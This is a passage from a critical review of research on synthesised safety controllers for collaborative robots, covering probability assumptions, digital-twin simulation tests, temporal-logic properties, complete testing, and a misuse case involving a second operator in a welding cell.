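These results all depend on probabilities and scores that the researchers chose without accident data. Gleirscher and colleagues say they built the model to rely more on rankings than on exact values. They argue that it is easier to judge which of two safety modes is more dangerous than to put a number on either, and that observation can provide better numbers later.

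The toy cell from earlier shows the limits of this reply. With a sensor that fails 5% of the time, stopping for the operator cuts injuries per weld from 0.02 to 0.001, a factor of 20. If the sensor actually fails 20% of the time, stopping cuts them only to 0.004, a factor of 5. Stopping still ranks as the safer policy, but the first estimate overstated the reduction factor fourfold. A wrong guess at how often the operator walks in would change both injury figures in proportion but would not change the reduction factor.

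The reply is therefore fairly convincing for the broad ordering of controllers. Stopping is safer than slowing down, and slowing down is safer than doing nothing, under almost any reasonable guesses. But the reply does not justify the percentages, because the rise from 87% to 97% depends directly on the assumed probabilities. So does any check that the probability of a mishap stays below a required threshold.

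Rankings are also not enough when the model adds scores together. An engineer needs to know what a point is worth to decide whether 7.69 more points of productivity justify 9 more points of risk. Adjusting a single score could also easily reverse the order of configurations with close results, such as those with risk scores of 58 and 59.

Gleirscher and colleagues are not quite consistent about where the model's probabilities came from. In one passage of the preprint they say that the laboratory replica matched the factory cell closely enough for them to build a model with all relevant parameters, "particularly, probabilities". In another they say that they could not collect data from the replica and had to make best guesses. The second account is safer to rely on. They plan to make the probabilities of sensor failure and human error adjustable, so that an engineer could vary each guess and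 see when the preferred controller changes.

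## What the digital twin tests showed

Gleirscher and colleagues translated the selected controller into a C# program and ran it in a simulation of the welding cell.

### From policy to program

PRISM supplies the policy as a list of transitions. YAP takes the controller's part of that list, which contains no chance events, and turns each transition into a rule. Each rule has a condition, which combines current readings from the cell with the phase of each hazard, and an effect, which is a new safety mode, a new activity or a safety function such as a warning light. The translation must also specify details the model leaves open, such as which measured distances count as "close".

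The finished program runs in a loop:

1. It waits until a monitored value or the phase of a hazard changes.
2. It checks whether the policy contains a response to the new combination of values.
3. If so, it sends the commands and updates the phase of the hazard.
4. If not, it does nothing.

The simulator is also written in C# and uses the Unity game engine for its graphics. The operator, robot arm, welder, range finder and light barrier are separate components that exchange messages. A process controller assigns the normal tasks. The safety controller receives the state of the light barrier, the distance from the range finder and progress reports from the process controller. Its requests to change the mode or activity override whatever the robot or welder is doing. Another component records the messages with their times, producing the traces that the researchers checked.

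The same framework can exchange commands with a real robot. *A modular digital twinning framework for safety assurance of collaborative robotics* (Douthwaite, Lesage, Gleirscher and colleagues, 2021) describes it as supporting digital models, digital shadows and digital twins. A digital model is usually a simulation with no live link to the physical object, while data flow one way in a shadow and both ways in a twin. By that usage, the controller tests used a digital model, because they did not involve the physical cell.

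### Checking the translation

A correct policy can still become a faulty program if the code generator has a bug or an engineer assigns a distance to the wrong zone. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, consider the generator hard, if not infeasible, to verify comprehensively. They add that safety standards require testing anyway before a system enters service.

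Gleirscher and colleagues reused the properties from model checking for this purpose, but had to change their form. A statement such as "with probability above 0.99" cannot be true or false of a single recording, which either contains a mishap or does not. They therefore dropped the probabilities and added a time limit for detection. For HC, the detection property becomes

G (ζ ∧ inactive → ζ U[0,d] active)

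Here d is the time the controller has to register HC after the sensor reports it. The other property covers what happens next:

(F final → (G (active → F mitigated) ∧ G (mitigated → F inactive))) ∧ G ¬mishap

The tested property requires every active hazard to reach the mitigated phase and then the inactive phase if the production cycle finishes. It also requires that no mishap ever occur, whether or not the cycle finishes. A run where the cell got stuck would automatically satisfy the mitigation requirement, so this property is a weak test of whether work resumes. The coverage rules partly compensate by requiring the tests as a whole to reach every valid phase of every hazard.

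### One hundred runs of one scenario

All the runs followed the same use case. The operator reaches across the workbench while the robot is using it (HRW), then walks into the cell (HS) and up to the welder (HC). The operator pauses on the way to the bench, at the bench, on entering the cell and at the welder. An algorithm drew these four waiting times at random, keeping the operator's part under 20 seconds. Varying the times changes when the operator reaches the bench or the welder relative to the robot's work.

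Lesage and Alexander (2021), who both also worked on the welding-cell controller, proposed in *SASSI* to measure such tests by the situations they cover. For the welding cell, every welder action, robot action and arm position had to occur both while the operator was reaching across the bench and while the operator was entering the cell. This criterion is sensible, but it counts the machines' actions and positions separately, so it does not require every combination of welder action and arm position.

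The 100 runs achieved full coverage, and every trace satisfied the properties. The whole suite took less than two hours on a laptop.

By the rule of three, n independent tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 100 runs, the limit is 3%. If the true rate were exactly 3%, all 100 runs would still pass about 5% of the time. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 clean runs, which would have taken up to 60 hours at the same speed. That would have been easy, but it would have tightened the limit only for this scenario, in which the simulated operator never goes to the welder first, turns back halfway or hesitates at the edge of a zone.

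The preprint reports no injected sensor faults either, and describes varying only the waiting times. The tests therefore do not show how the program behaves when a sensor fails, even though the mathematical model includes such failures and the researchers' first question covers them.

Simulating sensor errors was already an established option in robot testing. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (2016) describes tests of a robot that hands table legs to a person. The simulator included random errors in the pressure, gaze, location and voice sensors, for example when something blocked the robot's view.

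### Reaction times

Gleirscher and colleagues also timed 1,000 cycles of the controller. Cycles that needed no mitigation took less than 1 millisecond on average. The longest took about 40 milliseconds and occurred when a hazard became active and the controller had to switch modes.

Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 6 centimetres in 40 milliseconds, so the program looks fast enough for a cell divided into a few large zones. But the measurement leaves out the sensor's delay and the time the arm needs to stop. The laptop also ran ordinary Windows, which does not guarantee response times, so a cycle could take longer. Gleirscher and colleagues expect shorter times on the physical system.

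The preprint gives the detection limit d as 0.25 milliseconds, which is hard to reconcile with the 40-millisecond peak. Both figures could be right if the controller registers a hazard well before it finishes responding, but the printed algorithm sends the controller's commands before updating the hazard's phase. The preprint does not explain the difference, and one of the units may be wrong.

### The second operator

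The researchers also ran a misuse case, a scenario meant to expose the limits of the design. One operator reached across the workbench while another walked to the welder. The controller responded correctly to the first operator. It did not treat the second as a hazard or signal him to leave, and the welder stayed active beside him.

The failure stems from the assumption that the cell has only one operator. The engineer's script therefore rules out HRW together with HC, so the policy has no response to that combination. Without a response, the program does nothing, even though the range finder may well have detected the second operator.

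Gleirscher and colleagues reply that a fuller risk assessment would normally catch this case and that it was not relevant to this process. They left it out to keep the example simple, and they say they would need to revise the hazard model for several operators. Their definition of a valid controller allows for such failures, provided the nearest scenario in which it fails involves implausible inputs.

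I don't find it implausible that a second person, such as a colleague or maintenance worker, could walk into a factory cell. A single operator might also cause the problem by leaving a tool in the light barrier and then walking to the welder. A basic controller that stops everything when a sensor fires would have switched off the welder.

Revising the model for two operators would fix this case but not other unforeseen ones. A more general remedy would be to stop the cell whenever the readings form a combination that the model rules out. This would cause some unnecessary stops, such as when a sensor briefly gives a wrong reading, but it seems a better default than carrying on. The University of York's guidance on simulation for safety assurance, *2.7 Using simulation*, discusses a similar welding cell and includes provision for out-of-scope situations.

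### Testing the code completely

Gleirscher's later work with Jan Peleska replaces random runs with a complete test suite. Under certain assumptions, a program passes every test if and only if its behaviour is equivalent to that of the intended controller. *Sound Development of Safety Supervisors* (Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska, 2022) applies this method to the welding cell with the same three hazards.

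YAP generates a simpler description of the controller alongside the code, to serve as a test reference. This reference is a finite state machine whose states are combinations of hazard phases, such as "HS active, the rest inactive". Each transition has an input condition and an output. The controller must treat all readings that satisfy the same condition alike, so one example reading per condition is enough. An established algorithm, the H-Method, produces a finite set of input sequences. A test program feeds these to the code and compares the code's outputs with those of the reference.

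The guarantee holds only if the code has no more internal states than the tests allow for and uses the same conditions as the reference. The generated code is plain enough to check both requirements with standard text-search tools. If they are met, passing the suite amounts to a proof that the code and the reference behave identically, which is much stronger than a failure rate below 3%.

However, the proof covers less of the cell than the simulation did. The tested code was in C++, whereas the digital twin used C#, although the same reference can be used for both. The test program imitated the platform the controller would run on, and the tests involved no robot. Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska leave tests of the complete system, with the robot and welding machine, to future work.

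They also assume that the requirements are complete and the model of the cell is trustworthy. Complete testing would probably not have caught the failure with two operators. Where the reference has no response to an input, the code should do nothing, so a program that ignores the second operator would pass.

Having YAP generate both the code and the reference is also risky, because the same mistake could appear in both. Gleirscher and Peleska propose checking the test suite against the original model to find errors in the reference. The 2022 paper explains in detail how to qualify the testing tools under strict aviation rules, but it doesn't cover qualifying the model checker, which it describes as more complicated and still a subject of research.

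### The mobile robot and the missing physical trial

Stefanakos and colleagues applied the simulation approach to the iAM-R, a robot arm on a mobile base. The robot carries a metal blank to a milling machine and the finished part to a tumbler that smooths it. The operator programs the milling machine and supervises the work at the tumbler. The researchers assumed the hazard probabilities, as in the welding cell, and searched 456,976 combinations of controller settings in just under an hour.

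Gleirscher and Calinescu then tried one controller in a digital twin and published the log of a single run of about five minutes. The operator joins the robot at the tumbler at 19:46:00. The controller requests a stop at 19:46:14, and the robot enters the stopped state a second later. The operator finishes and moves away, and at 19:46:37 the controller allows normal work again.

The run shows that the controller can stop the robot and let it resume. The paper does not explain why 14 seconds passed between the operator's logged arrival at the robot and the stop request. The log may record the operator's destination before the operator gets there. The delay did no harm in this run because the robot was idle. But if the operator did stand next to the robot for those 14 seconds, the same delay would be dangerous with a moving robot.

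Neither team tested its controller on the physical machines. Gleirscher and colleagues could not test theirs on the welding cell because Covid-19 restrictions prevented access to the Sheffield laboratory, and they planned to make physical tests a focus of future work. Stefanakos and colleagues also planned to move their controller to the real iAM-R. An undated University of York page reports that James Law, who worked on both studies, hoped to demonstrate the real-life potential of the project's approaches within five years. As of December 2026, no trial of either controller on its physical robot appears to have been published.

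Such a trial matters because a simulator contains only the delays, faults and movements programmed into it. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) recommends simulation for finding hazards early, when changes are cheap, but states that it cannot replace the later testing and validation phase. This limitation is a good reason for the change from "validated" to "tested" in the published abstract of Gleirscher and colleagues.

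### Evidence for an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Gleirscher and colleagues say their results "can contribute evidence" to one, which is a fair claim mainly because it is modest.

For the welding cell, the argument would need evidence that the hazard list is complete, that the model describes the real cell, that the policy meets the safety limits, that the code follows the policy, and that the sensors and machines react correctly and in time. Model checking gives good evidence about the policy. The twin tests add some evidence about the code, and complete testing could add much more. The completeness of the hazard list, the accuracy of the model and the behaviour of the real equipment still need evidence from other sources.

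Work on other robots has the same limit. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes an architecture in which a formally verified safety function monitors an autonomous robot and intervenes when necessary. According to the paper, even with that verification, a full safety argument must define safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance.

A digital twin could also be useful once a robot is in use. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* proposes including one in a safety case that engineers update during operation, to reduce uncertainty and cover more situations. For the welding cell, the simulated misuse case has already made the one-operator assumption explicit. An assurance case would have to turn that assumption into a requirement and show how the factory enforces it, perhaps with a gate that admits one person at a time.
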